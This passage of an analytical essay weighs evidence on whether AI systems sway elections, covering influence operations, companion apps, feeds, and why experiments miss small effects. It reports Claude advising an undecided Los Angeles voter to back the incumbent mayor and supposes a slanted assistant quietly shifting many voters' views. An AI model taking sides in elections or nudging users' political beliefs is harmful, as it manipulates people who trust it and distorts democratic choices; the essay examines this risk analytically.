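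Tadepalli's evidence on foreign influence operations has a similar problem. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence that making text easier to produce doesn't create an audience. But the report dates from 2024 and covers only operations OpenAI had caught, which were probably among the clumsier ones.

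### Influence that would be hard to see

Some voters now start the conversation with an AI themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who couldn't decide whom to support for mayor of Los Angeles and asked Claude, which advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass. A campaign's texts may go unanswered, whereas a voter who chooses to ask an AI wants its opinion and probably trusts it more than a campaign's chatbot. There is no sign that anyone had optimised Claude's advice, but a slight slant in a popular assistant could reach far more undecided people than any campaign's texts.

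Products that optimise for engagement also have the attention that campaigns lack. Tadepalli says little about companion apps and deliberately leaves out AI that controls what a platform recommends, so the essay's conclusion doesn't cover feeds. The reward models of one companion app, Chai, kept more users active a month later. A system that talks to someone every day has many chances to change their beliefs, though holding their attention doesn't mean that it does. The clearest evidence of a deployed optimiser changing political opinions comes from a feed, whose users didn't have to agree to a debate.

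In most of these cases, nobody is taking measurements that could reveal an effect. If 1% of people reply to a chatbot and it changes 5% of their votes, the average effect on everyone it texts is 0.05 percentage points. By the usual rule for split tests, detecting an effect that small would take about 16 million people in each group, more than twice the population of Wisconsin. A test that randomly gave the people who reply either a political or a neutral conversation would need only about 1,600 per group, but a campaign has little reason to use half of its conversations on neutral topics.

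The evidence makes some possibilities very unlikely. If a few weeks of Facebook's ranking or political ads had strongly changed most users' opinions, the 2020 experiments would have detected it. If campaign chatbots could win over a large share of the people they texted, far more than 1% would have had to reply, and campaigns would have noticed.

Neither polls nor most of these experiments could reliably detect a small change spread across many people, such as a shift of half a percentage point, which can decide a close election. Large changes in a few people are just as easy to miss, because the experiments mainly measured averages. If 3% of users moved by a full standard deviation and everyone else stayed the same, the average would move by only 0.03 standard deviations, about the limit of what the Meta feed experiments could detect. Three percent of Facebook's 231 million monthly users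 in the United States at the time is about 7 million people.
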